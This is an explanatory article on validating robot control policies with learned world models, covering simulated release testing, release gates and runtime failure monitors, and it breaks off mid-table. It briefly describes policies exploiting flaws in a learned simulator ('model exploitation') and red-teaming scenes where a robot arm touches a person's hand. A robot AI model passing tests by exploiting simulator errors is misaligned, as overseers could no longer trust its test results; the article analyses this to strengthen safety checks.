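# Continuous safety validation of robots with world models during deployment

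## What it means to validate a robot that keeps changing

Continuous safety validation means checking a robot's safety repeatedly over its working life, instead of once before release. One proposed method relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next given the current situation and an action. Engineers keep the world model current with new data from the robot. They use it when training the robot's control program, before releasing an updated version, and while the robot acts.

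A policy is a learned program that controls a robot by turning its observations and instructions into actions. A safety test result applies to one policy under the conditions tested, but both the policy and the conditions change after release. Rubber wears, a supplier changes the shape of a box, and engineers fine-tune the policy (train it further) on data from the field, so the robot no longer runs the policy that passed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a good fit to past data is no direct evidence about changed conditions. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) presents Robo-COP, a system that retrains a robot arm's policy on the arm's own attempts at its tasks, and warns that the new policy may perform worse than the old one.

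Retesting the physical robot after every change is slow. 1X, a company that builds humanoid robots, says a full evaluation in varied homes takes days to weeks. Each saved version of a policy needs hundreds to thousands of trials to produce statistically significant results, and one round of training can produce dozens of versions. Developers could use a world model to run most of those trials on a computer.

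### Validation, verification and monitoring

A safety property is a stated condition the robot must not violate, such as never touching a person's hand with a moving gripper. Verification means proving that a system meets a written specification. Validation is broader and means gathering evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) gives working definitions of both. Under these definitions, engineers have validated a robot when tests under disturbances find no failure, or when the probability of failure is below some threshold, and they have verified it when they can prove it safe under every disturbance.

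Either way, somebody has to supply a model of the disturbances, which Roy and colleagues thought nearly impossible outside a very narrow set of tasks and environments. They even suggested that the traditional requirements might conflict directly with many of the goals of learning. A world model partly addresses their complaint because it learns from data what engineers could not write down, but it also omits whatever the data left out.

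A runtime monitor is a program that watches the robot as it acts and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. A safety filter goes further and replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. The monitor has to check the physical effects of the robot's actions, because the commands sent to the robot are poor evidence of those effects. For example, a closed gripper does not establish that the robot is holding anything (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026, *Physical AI*). When the sensors cannot settle a question, the monitor should be able to return "unknown".

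### What a world model computes

At time $t$ the robot has a history $h_t$, made up of all its observations so far and all the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues write a world model in two parts. An encoder compresses the history into a latent state $z_t$, a compact internal description of the situation:

$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$$

A predictor then gives, for any action $a_t$, a probability distribution over what comes next:

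$$p_\theta(z_{t+1},\, o_{t+1},\, c_t \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $c_t$ is a safety cost that registers the violation of a safety property, and $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters. (The survey's full version also predicts a task reward and a signal for events such as the end of the task.)

The encoder needs the history because a single camera image omits information such as friction or an object hidden behind another. A latent state can be good enough for the task but not for safety, because two histories that are equivalent for predicting task reward may still differ in the one variable that determines whether an action is safe.

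A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting situation, in the real world or inside a world model. Inside the model, the policy picks an action, the predictor returns the next state and a cost, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps. Engineers can run a thousand rollouts and use the share in which the policy violates a safety property to estimate how often it would do so. The estimate applies only to the world the model describes. Because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, small errors can accumulate over a long rollout.

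A latent world model predicts only the latent state $z$, so its rollouts take little compute, but people cannot look at a latent state and check that the hazard is still represented. A video model predicts camera frames, which people can inspect and other programs can score. However, frames are harder to predict well, and a realistic picture can hide wrong physics. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "world model" for systems whose predicted future changes with the robot's actions in a way that is useful for control, so generating plausible video is not enough. This is the right definition for safety work because a safety verdict is a claim about what a particular action leads to.

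When engineers run a policy inside a world model, the model serves as a learned simulator. Engineers write a physics simulator from equations and rules, and they can list the assumptions behind it. A learned simulator rests on assumptions about its training data and how far it generalises beyond them, which are harder to list.

People use these models for more than simulation. In planning, the robot uses the model during operation to predict the results of several action sequences, then carries out the best one. In learning from imagined experience, the policy trains on rollouts generated by the model. The policy may later run without the model, but it can keep the biases of those rollouts. In evaluation, developers test a policy inside the model, which issues no actions itself. *WorldGym* (2025), for example, needs a single starting image and preserves the relative ranking of different versions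 of a policy.

According to Wang and colleagues, an evaluation's value as evidence depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the policy and whether the simulated conditions cover those in which the robot will work. The technology does not enforce this independence. For example, NVIDIA's open-source video model DreamDojo supports both planning and policy evaluation, as The Decoder reported in *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*.

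### The loop, step by step

In this invented example, a stockroom arm lifts 0.6-kilogram glass jars out of crates and sets them on a shelf. Its policy has learned to squeeze with 6 newtons and to lift with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. It must satisfy two safety properties: never drop a jar, and never press on the glass with more than 12 newtons. A technician then replaces the worn gripper pads with new ones from another supplier, which look the same but have half the friction.

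Two pads hold a jar by friction as long as the squeezing force $F$ satisfies

$$F \ge \frac{m(g+a)}{2\mu}$$

where $m$ is the mass of the jar, $g$ is gravity, $a$ is the upward acceleration and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. With the old pads ($\mu = 0.8$) the arm needed 4.4 newtons and had a comfortable margin. With the new ones ($\mu = 0.4$) it needs 8.9. Nobody has touched the software, and a policy that passed its tests now squeezes too weakly.

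The next morning, as the arm moves, the system compares the world model's predictions with what it observes. The model predicts that the jar will rise with the gripper, but the camera shows it sliding down between the pads. If a runtime monitor detects the mismatch early enough, it can stop the lift while the jar is still an inch above the crate.

When an outcome doesn't match the prediction, the system logs both, along with the images, the commanded force, and the versions of the policy and world model that were running. A single slip could have happened because the jar was wet, but forty slips with all kinds of jars suggest a problem with the gripper. For this reason, *Physical AI* distinguishes errors in estimating the state, infeasible plans, failed skills and external changes, and treats repeated discrepancies as grounds for checking the robot's models of its own actions.

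Now the engineers fine-tune the world model on the logged lifts until it predicts the slide. They have to do this before they change the policy, because the old world model still simulates the old pads, and a squeeze of 6 newtons would pass every test in it. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) uses the same order in its simulator experiments: collect new runs, adapt the world model to them, generate imagined runs, then update the policy. The world model there trains on both failures and successes, while the policy imitates successful runs, expert demonstrations and screened imagined runs. The stockroom's world model needs failures too, because without slipping jars in its data it would have little basis for predicting a slip.

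Suppose that the policy update comes next, and that training on real and imagined lifts produces a candidate that squeezes with 14 newtons. (Training can settle on behaviour that works only because the model is wrong, a hazard that *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls model exploitation.) The engineers run the candidate in the updated simulator, over many jars and starting positions, and score each rollout against the two safety properties. The candidate never drops a jar, but it breaks the 12-newton limit every time.

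The release gate, the rule that decides whether an updated policy may replace the running one, therefore rejects it. A second candidate passes because it squeezes with 9 newtons and lifts more gently, at 0.5 metres per second squared, which reduces the required force to 7.7 newtons.

Robo-COP has a working gate of this general kind, though it runs on live task attempts and involves no world model. A candidate replaces the current policy only if its task success rate in a trial window stays within a set margin of the recent rate, and if skills added by earlier updates have not declined by more than a second margin. A language model also reviews whether the candidate achieved the skills it was trained for. The system discards a candidate that has had too few attempts to judge. A safety gate should copy that last rule, so that missing evidence never counts as a pass. The other rules would need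 to change to score safety properties separately, because Zhang and colleagues score task success, and the 14-newton candidate succeeds at every task.

The engineers keep monitoring the arm after release. Suppose that on a humid morning condensation forms on the jars and friction falls to 0.3. The arm now needs to grip with 10.3 newtons, and jars start to slip again. Rolling back to the previous version of the policy, the textbook response, would make the arm drop more jars because that version squeezes with only 6 newtons. The engineers also tested it with pads they have since discarded. A rollback restores the software but doesn't change the hardware or the weather, so the fallback needs a current test result as much as the candidate does. Without that result, the arm should stop and leave the jars to people.

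### Three timescales

These steps run at very different speeds. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* gives a control frequency of 15 hertz for a policy that runs on the robot's own computer, so a check on every action has to finish within about 67 milliseconds. The real-time version of DreamDojo generates 10 frames a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. The two figures come from different set-ups, but they suggest why a check on each action tends to need something faster than a video model. Many policies output their actions in short chunks, which allows a little more time for each check.

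A task takes seconds to minutes. In that time, a monitor can check whether the jar is getting closer to the shelf, and the robot can try another grasp or call for help. DreamDojo's rollouts stay stable for over a minute, long enough to cover a short task.

Optimistically, retraining and simulated retesting take minutes to hours per update. In Robo-COP, work on the task pauses while a candidate trains. A stockroom may not want to pause, in which case the arm keeps working under a policy its owners know is out of date, and the faster checks have to protect the jars until the update is ready.

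### How much of the loop exists

Among published systems, Waymo's robotaxis come closest to running the whole loop in service. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic that flags poor driving in the logs of trips without a human driver. Waymo generates better alternatives, retrains the driving model on them, and tests the result in a learned simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. The new version goes on the road only after Waymo's safety framework has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk. According to *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo assesses readiness against twelve acceptance criteria and repeats the analysis before safety-relevant software updates. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer on the car that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes.

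All of this is Waymo's own account, which gives no turnaround time for an update and describes no rollback. Waymo's cycle also starts from bad driving, whereas the stockroom's starts from a wrong prediction. Waymo (2026) has introduced a generative simulator, the Waymo World Model, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement came without benchmark results or independent evaluations. The robotaxi case also may not carry over directly to the stockroom because a robot arm, unlike a car, has to touch things to do its job, and *WorldGym* lists realistic object interaction among the things that remain hard to generate.

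For arms and humanoids, no published system appears to join all the steps on robots in service, though the parts exist separately. Robo-COP logs data, retrains the policy, checks new versions before installing them, and can revert to earlier ones. Across ten simulated tasks, it raised average success on fresh trials to 73.8%, from 64.8% with a policy that never changed. Retraining on a fixed schedule and installing every new version unchecked reached 65.8%, only one percentage point more than the unchanged policy. Each method had one learning run per task, and the comparison changes both the timing of training and the checking of new versions, so it does not show how much the checking alone contributed. On three real tasks, the full system raised success from 38.3% to 50.0%.

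Fleets gather data on a larger scale. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) pools the experience of many robots, updates one shared policy and sends it back to them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained with up to 96 robots and tested each policy it evaluated in 120 physical trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. At the largest fleet size for each task, the policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2% of trials. Using separate robots makes this a clean test, but repeating it after each update would be laborious.

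Other work supplies the world model. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes a procedure that refines the world model with runs of the current policy, then uses the refined model to train the policy. *Dream to Remember* (2026) applied learning in imagination to a real robot arm. On three successive tasks, with 20 test episodes each, success rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points over a base policy that succeeded 50 to 55% of the time. But its world model was trained once, on six hours of play under human control, and then frozen, so after a change of gripper pads its predictions would still be based on the old ones.

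Wang and colleagues, whose search ran to September 2026, say one of the main limitations of their evidence is that few studies show the complete chain from prediction to consequence. People who want to close that gap disagree about what should justify trusting a robot. Some think engineers should test every updated policy in a learned simulator before release, because physical trials are too slow and expensive to repeat each time. Others would run the world model on the working robot, where a mismatch between prediction and observation can stop an action before it does harm. A third group would keep verifying the robot while it learns, so that each change to the policy stays within limits proven safe. The most cautious would test the simulator itself, and accept its results only within a declared range of conditions where tests on real robots have confirmed them.

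## The case for testing each new policy in a learned simulator

Engineers who retrain a robot every week need to test it every week, and trials on the physical robot are too slow for that. Some of the most important safety trials are also too dangerous to stage. Testing whether a policy would put plastic on a hot stove or leave broken glass on the floor requires someone to set up the scene and let the robot act. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that such scenes can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people, and that testing safety on hardware is often infeasible.

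A physics simulator removes the danger but takes a lot of work to set up. Someone has to find or build a digital copy of every object. Soft objects and people are hard to simulate even with a digital copy, and making the simulated images resemble camera footage can take months of expert effort. This might still be worth doing for the stockroom's glass jars, because the objects are few and rigid and one equation describes the grip. But a general-purpose policy accepts instructions about anything on the table, so someone would have to keep adding new objects to the simulator.

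A video model has learned from a huge amount of footage what laptops, scissors and hands look like and how they move. If it can also learn how a robot's movements change the picture, engineers can test a policy in any scene they can photograph or describe. Learned simulators are built on this premise, which Google DeepMind has tested against real robots in some detail.

### How the Veo system runs a test

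The system is built on Veo 2, a model that generates video from text. Veo 2 compresses video into a numerical form and learns to remove noise from that form. To make a clip, it starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step.

A simulator has to respond to actions, and a text-to-video model does not, so the team fine-tuned Veo 2 on a large set of robot recordings covering many tasks and scenes. The fine-tuned model takes the current camera image and a sequence of future robot poses (the positions the arms are about to move through) and predicts the images that would follow.

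The robot is ALOHA 2, a two-armed machine that works at a table. It has four cameras (one above, one at the side and one on each wrist) because too much is hidden from any single view. The team tiles the four images into one picture and trains the model to generate the whole picture at once, which helps keep the views consistent with each other.

The policies under test are versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which turns camera images and a written instruction into one second of arm motion at a time. A test begins with a real first frame from the four cameras. The policy reads the frame and the instruction and outputs its next movements, and the video model generates the frames those movements would produce. The policy then reads the new frames, and the process repeats for 8 seconds. A person then watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

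Engineers call this a closed loop because the policy reacts to the results of its own actions. If it knocks a banana sideways in the simulation, it can reach again, as it would on a real table. The loop also feeds the simulator's mistakes back to the policy. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) points out that different world models can lead the same policy into different sequences of actions, so two simulators may test quite different behaviour.

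To test a policy on something new, the team edits the first frame. An image-editing model alters the overhead photograph according to a written request, for example to add a pink brush to a scene that contains a banana. Another fine-tuned version of Veo 2 fills in the other three camera views to match, and the team changes the object in the robot's instruction from the banana to the brush. The rollout then proceeds as before.

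### Two measures of agreement

Developers usually judge a simulator by comparing its success rates for several policies with the rates on real robots. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line. For real rates $R_i$ and predicted rates $\hat R_i$, with averages $\bar R$ and $\bar{\hat R}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat R_i-\bar{\hat R})^2}}$$

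It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means a perfect rising line.

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures mistakes in the ordering. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator placed on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real gap among them. It then averages these worst mistakes over all $n$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(\hat R_i<\hat R_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

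The bracketed term equals 1 when the order of a pair differs between simulation and reality, and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of 0 means that the simulator ordered every pair correctly.

Take three invented policies:

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 35% |
| C | 65% | 40% |

The real rates average 75% and the predicted rates 45%. The real rates differ from their average by 15, −5 and −10 points, and the predicted rates differ from theirs by 15, −10 and −5. The products of the paired differences add up to 225 + 50 + 50 = 325. The squared differences add up to 350 for each set of rates, so the correlation is $r = 325/350 \approx 0.93$.

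A ranks first in both simulation and reality, so it contributes 0 to the MMRV. The simulator ranks C above B, but B is better by 0.05 in reality, so B and C contribute 0.05 each. The MMRV is $(0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 \approx 0.033$.

The simulator underrates every policy by 25 to 35 points, yet both scores look excellent because neither reflects an error that lowers all the rates together. An engineer who wants the best of the three policies will correctly choose A, but one who needs to know how often A fails will get 40% when the true rate is 10%.

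### What the real trials confirmed

The Gemini Robotics Team ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight policy checkpoints (saved versions) on five tasks. For ordinary scenes, it used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The scenes varied in object position, clutter and backdrop. Some instructions contained typos, some were in another language, and others were reworded or made more or less specific. The simulator ranked the eight checkpoints accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but rose with them in a nearly straight line.

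The team then tested four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. It edited the changes into the simulator's starting images, rebuilt the same scenes as closely as it could on real tables, and compared the results. For the checkpoint that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that the toys would affect success least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. Across the kinds of change, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. Unlike in the worked example, both measures here compare conditions for a single policy.

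An MMRV above zero means that the simulator did not order every pair of conditions correctly. The correlation is also based on only four points, or perhaps five if the unchanged scenes count. Even with five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result is encouraging, but a correlation of 0.86 across fifty conditions would be stronger support.

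The team also compared five checkpoints under each kind of change. The predictions followed the real results well for cloths and toys. With unfamiliar objects, all the checkpoints did so badly that there was little difference between them to rank.

The videos helped explain these failures. When told to put the pink brush in the bowl, the policy reached for the banana, and many of the failures with new objects were of this kind. The success rate alone would not have distinguished that error from a clumsy grip. Engineers who see the policy reach for the wrong object know to collect more demonstrations with unfamiliar objects.

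It may seem reassuring that the simulator's success rates are too low, since an engineer who relies on them will at least not expect too much. For safety properties, this reasoning fails. An arm that misses the jar in simulation never gets the chance to squeeze it too hard, and an arm that stops short of a block never touches the hand beside it. A simulator can therefore underestimate success and underestimate harm for the same reason. (Other learned simulators err in the opposite direction and show missed grasps as successes.)

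A simulator that ranks policies well is still useful for a release gate. Robo-COP's gate, for instance, compares a candidate's success rate with the recent rate, and such a simulator can support that kind of comparison. A rule such as "fewer than one dropped jar in a thousand lifts" needs an accurate rate, and no such accuracy is claimed for the Veo trials.

### Searching for dangerous behaviour

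Red teaming means deliberately looking for situations in which a system fails. The Gemini Robotics Team did this by generating hazardous scenes and running a policy in them. It wanted scenes in which the danger depends on how the robot moves. It left out requests whose wording already shows they are dangerous, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter placed in front of any policy can refuse those without a simulation.

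Each scenario pairs an image of the table with a user's request. A separate critic model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, discarded every scenario that failed any of three conditions. The scene had to contain something unsafe to handle, such as a knife or a full glass. The safe course had to depend on both the image and the words. The situation also had to be ambiguous. For example, the request might be "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is dangerous, or "put it on the counter" when part of the counter is too close to a person. Other scenarios required a particular grip or path, like holding a knife by the handle, or had a person within the robot's reach.

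In one rollout, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a human hand was in the scene. The gripper reached for the block and made contact with the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without moving a pair of scissors out of the way, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

The simulator does not have to be right every time, because people can check a simulated accident with props, and a false alarm takes only the time needed to set up the scene. Engineers can also keep every confirmed scene and run each later policy through it, so that an update does not bring back an old fault unnoticed. A test that finds no hazards is harder to interpret. The team gives examples of hazards it found and confirmed, but no false alarm rate and no estimate of how many hazards the simulator missed.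 It recommends combining large-scale testing in simulation with careful, small-scale testing on hardware, and its evidence supports that combination better than it supports replacing the hardware tests.

The team also lists the system's weaknesses. Contact remains difficult to simulate, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another. Rollouts last 8 seconds, and the team still aims to generate consistent views for a minute or more. People scored all the videos by hand. The team also wants faster video generation to make larger tests practical.

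The difficulty with contact matters most for safety, because a robot arm does much of its damage by touching things. Video also does not record force. A gripper squeezing a jar with 9 newtons looks much the same as one squeezing with 14, so the stockroom's engineers could not check their 12-newton limit from generated frames. They would have to read the force from the policy's commands or use a world model that predicts touch as well as images.

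### Replacing the human scorer

*WorldGym*, by Quevedo and colleagues, replaces the human scorer with GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The policy runs in a closed loop inside a video world model, starting from a single image, and GPT-4o checks whether the robot completed the task. It can give partial credit, so developers can tell which of two failing policies got closer to the goal.

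Its main test covers three openly available policies on 17 tasks, with 10 trials per task:

| Policy | Real success | Success in *WorldGym* |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The average rates are within 4 points of the real ones, much closer than ranking alone requires, though the match is looser for individual tasks, where the correlation is 0.78. The correct ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenVLA is so far ahead that almost any working simulator would rank it first. With 170 real trials per policy, the 1.5-point gap between the other two could easily be due to chance.

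As in the Veo system, developers can edit the starting image. Adding distracting objects reduced OpenVLA's success rate in simulation from 67.4% to 39.4% and Octo's from 23.8% to 4.1%. OpenVLA also had trouble telling a carrot from an orange by shape, and succeeded consistently only when the carrot was red. Engineers can use findings like these to decide what to try next on the real robot.

An automatic scorer makes a test with thousands of rollouts practical, but a scorer built for task success may be unsuitable for safety. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reran the same 17 tasks and, following the released *WorldGym* code, gave the scorer only frames 0, 20 and 40 of each rollout. Those frames are probably enough to show whether the carrot ended up on the plate, but they can easily miss a gripper that brushes a hand at frame 30. A safety scorer has to examine the whole rollout,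 and developers need to test it on videos of known violations before they rely on it.

### How far the result generalises

Runway, which sells video-generation models, has reported even closer agreement in a study of its own world model. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) simulated eight policies for a Franka Panda arm on tasks from RoboArena, a benchmark with results from real robots. They generated 1,450 rollouts, and about ten people rated each one for progress towards the goal, for a total of more than 16,000 ratings. The correlation between rated and real progress was 0.95, and the MMRV was 0.033.

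The raters identified the best and worst policies correctly. An MMRV of 0.033 over eight policies could result from a single misordered pair 13 points apart, but Chen and colleagues report that the swapped policies performed similarly. They also say that they tested ranking, not the accuracy of the success rates, and studied only one type of robot arm working at a table.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compares a different simulator with the RoboArena leaderboard. Its system, WorldArena, uses a vision-language model to score the videos against a written rubric. Over 4,188 rollouts of eight policies, its results had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard and a Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, of 0.970. Two simulators, one with human raters and one with an automatic scorer, have now come close to the same real-world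 ranking, which makes it less likely that Runway's result was due to chance or generous scoring.

Some video models will be less accurate. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested two world models on eight policies, using a physics simulator instead of real robots as the reference. Its own model ranked all eight correctly and missed their success rates by an average of 2.8 points. The other, a publicly released video model fine-tuned on the same family of tasks, had a correlation of 0.91. But it underrated the three strongest policies, whose true success rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Its predictions were therefore 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which put the best policy last of the three. A developer who relied on them to choose among these policies would have picked the one with the 82% success rate.

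*GigaWorld-1* (2026) studied seven world models on eight manipulation tasks, with more than 324,000 rollouts, and found that a simulator's reliability depends on its training data, how it represents actions, its memory and how developers measure its agreement with real robots. A good result for Veo or Runway's model therefore doesn't show that another simulator is reliable, and a company that builds its own has to repeat the comparison with its own robots.

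Developers may also have to repeat the comparison between simulated and real results as their policies change. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that agreement depends on which policies the developers tested. A simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. This is a serious difficulty for continuous validation because every update produces a policy that nobody has compared with reality before. Developers can address it by running a few real trials of each new candidate and checking that the simulator's results still match. This requires far less hardware testing than running every test on a real robot, but it doesn't eliminate the need for real trials.

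### The same idea on the road

In driving, dangerous tests are even harder to stage, and a company with a large fleet has plenty of recordings to start from. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light), the kinds of input the car's software uses on the road.

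Engineers can change the car's driving in a simulation, rearrange the road layout and other traffic, or describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. Changing the driving is the most useful for testing an updated policy. Suppose a robotaxi once gave way at a junction, and engineers want to know whether a new version could safely have gone ahead. The recording shows only what the cameras saw while the car waited. Methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce visibly flawed images when the new route differs too much from the old one, whereas Waymo says its model stays realistic because it generates the missing views. Those views are predictions, so the more the new policy's driving differs from the old, the less recorded evidence the simulation contains.

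Waymo can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data, and create scenes its cars have never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant on the road. The announcement included no benchmark results, so there is much less evidence for the model's accuracy than for the Veo system's. The pictures in the announcement show that the model can produce these scenes, but not that cars behave in them as they would on a real road.

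Waymo's 2026 recalls illustrate that a company can simulate a hazard without its cars being able to handle it on the road. One of the scenes in the February announcement was a flooded residential street. According to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese-language column, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May because some could not avoid flooded parts of the road. In late June it recalled 3,871 because some might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. The column cautions against blaming the world model, since a car may fail to recognise a closure, or may recognise it but prioritise avoiding another danger. Any test programme would include flooding and roadworks, but these hazards can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that nobody tested. The column argues that companies should put more effort into turning each failure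 on the road into new training and test scenes, which requires them to notice the failure first.

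## The case for a world model that watches the robot as it runs

A test before release covers only the situations someone thought to include, and conditions can change afterward. The stockroom's jars were dry in the engineers' simulations but wet on the morning they slipped. People who take this problem seriously want to keep the world model running during deployment and use it to check for hazards continuously. Engineers then don't have to foresee every hazard, as long as the robot can stop or change course in time.

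Prediction is also easier during deployment than in a release test. The model starts from the current camera images and predicts a second or two ahead, so its errors have less time to build up than in a long rollout.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The simplest monitor predicts what the sensors will read, compares the prediction with the actual readings, and stops the robot if the error passes a threshold. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) traces this idea to 2006 work by Silva and colleagues and applies it to DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy and a world model together. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running as the monitor.

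At each time $t$ the model predicts the next 16 steps. Once those steps have passed, the monitor computes the average error

$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|, \qquad n=16$$

where $x$ is the real sensor readings and $\hat x$ the predicted ones. The policy and the world model learned from the same data, so Domberg and Schildbach assume that when the model predicts badly, the policy is also in unfamiliar territory.

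In one simulation, a two-legged figure walked normally for 500 steps until the researchers raised gravity by 50%. It dropped to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to get up, and the error rose with each fall. In another, a robot arm was holding a ball in place when the researchers tripled the gear ratio of its elbow, so the same command turned the joint further. The error went from about 0.4 to about 1.0, with the largest mismatch in the elbow's rotation speed.

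The arm's error had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the healthy arm was finding and picking up the ball. A fixed error threshold low enough to catch the faulty elbow would also have stopped the arm during a normal grasp.

In a physical test, researchers flew a 600-gram quadcopter around a one-metre square and hit it with a broomstick. The model's prediction error spiked at the blow and returned to its baseline once the quadcopter regained its balance. The baseline error fluctuated more than in a simulated flight, and the model kept mispredicting vertical speed, probably because the real quadcopter climbed more slowly than the simulated one.

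Domberg and Schildbach plot these errors but set no threshold, so they have no detection or false alarm rates. Some of the changes they tried could not be distinguished from noise in the average error, though they were often still visible in individual readings. They also caution that a prediction error does not measure danger. For example, a car can easily correct an error in its position along the lane, but a sideways error is more serious.

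Averaging also delays the alarm. When a jar starts to slip, the first average that includes the slip covers 15 normal steps and one abnormal one. The slip takes 16 steps to fill the window, or about a second at 15 steps a second, which is long enough for a jar to fall from a shelf.

### Learning from good runs

A world model can also output a measure of its own uncertainty with each prediction, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for the outcome. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a small world model trained only on successful runs. A pretrained NVIDIA program compresses the camera images, and the model predicts a probability distribution for each number in the next compressed image. The distributions tend to be narrow in familiar situations and wide in unfamiliar ones. The monitor uses their average width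 as its alarm score.

Ward and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calculate an error margin that holds at a chosen rate under stated assumptions. They took the highest smoothed score from each of a set of good runs that the model had not trained on, and set the threshold so that 85% of these scores fell below it. A new good run should then set off a false alarm at most about 15% of the time. This holds only if the new run is exchangeable with these calibration runs, which roughly means that it comes from the same conditions. Ward and colleagues point out that wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings break this assumption, and a robot in service will meet all three.

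The method also needs enough calibration runs to keep false alarms rare. With seven, a new good run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eight, so it has a one-in-eight chance of scoring highest. Even a threshold set at the highest calibration score therefore gives a false alarm rate of 12.5%. Keeping the rate to 5% takes at least 19 calibration runs.

Ward and colleagues first tested the monitor on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. They compared 512 normal runs with 2,048 in which they recoloured the block or reduced its friction. Uncertainty was generally higher in the altered runs, including those with half the friction, the same change the stockroom's new gripper pads made.

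The second data set came from a data centre, where a technician more than 7,000 miles away steered a two-armed robot as it plugged in cables. The main failure was dropping the cable. The monitor caught 95.1% of the failed runs and raised false alarms on 12.1% of the successful ones. The best alternative method caught 91.3% of the failures and used about 20 times as many trained parameters.

These rates are averages over 32 ways of splitting the data, but they are rough because each test had only nine failed runs and seven good ones. The false alarm rate is also high for daily use. If the stockroom arm made 400 good lifts a day and each counted as a run, false alarms would stop it about 48 times.

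In one failed run, the robot dropped the cable, but uncertainty rose rapidly while the grippers still visibly held it. Ward and colleagues don't measure how much warning this gave. Uncertainty also rose during aborted grabs, which were rare in the training data but were not failures. Because a person was steering, the test doesn't show how well the monitor would work with a learned policy.

### Following a long task

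Whether a scene is a sign of failure can depend on what came before it. A jar still in the crate is normal before the arm grips it, but not after the arm has lifted. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that takes this history into account.

The policy proposes its next chunk of actions, and a version of the video model V-JEPA 2 predicts the latent state that would follow. A second network takes all the predictions since the start of the run and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. This network learned from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark when each failure began. Unlike Ward's monitor, it needs failed runs in its training data.

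The alarm threshold changes during the run:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$, and $\sigma_t$ measures their spread. Conformal prediction sets $\hat q$ so that no more than a chosen share of successful runs should ever cross the threshold.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues use two measures of accuracy. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The table compares Foresight with the best competing method on each measure.

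| Simulated tasks | Average steps | ROC-AUC | Best rival | Balanced accuracy | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
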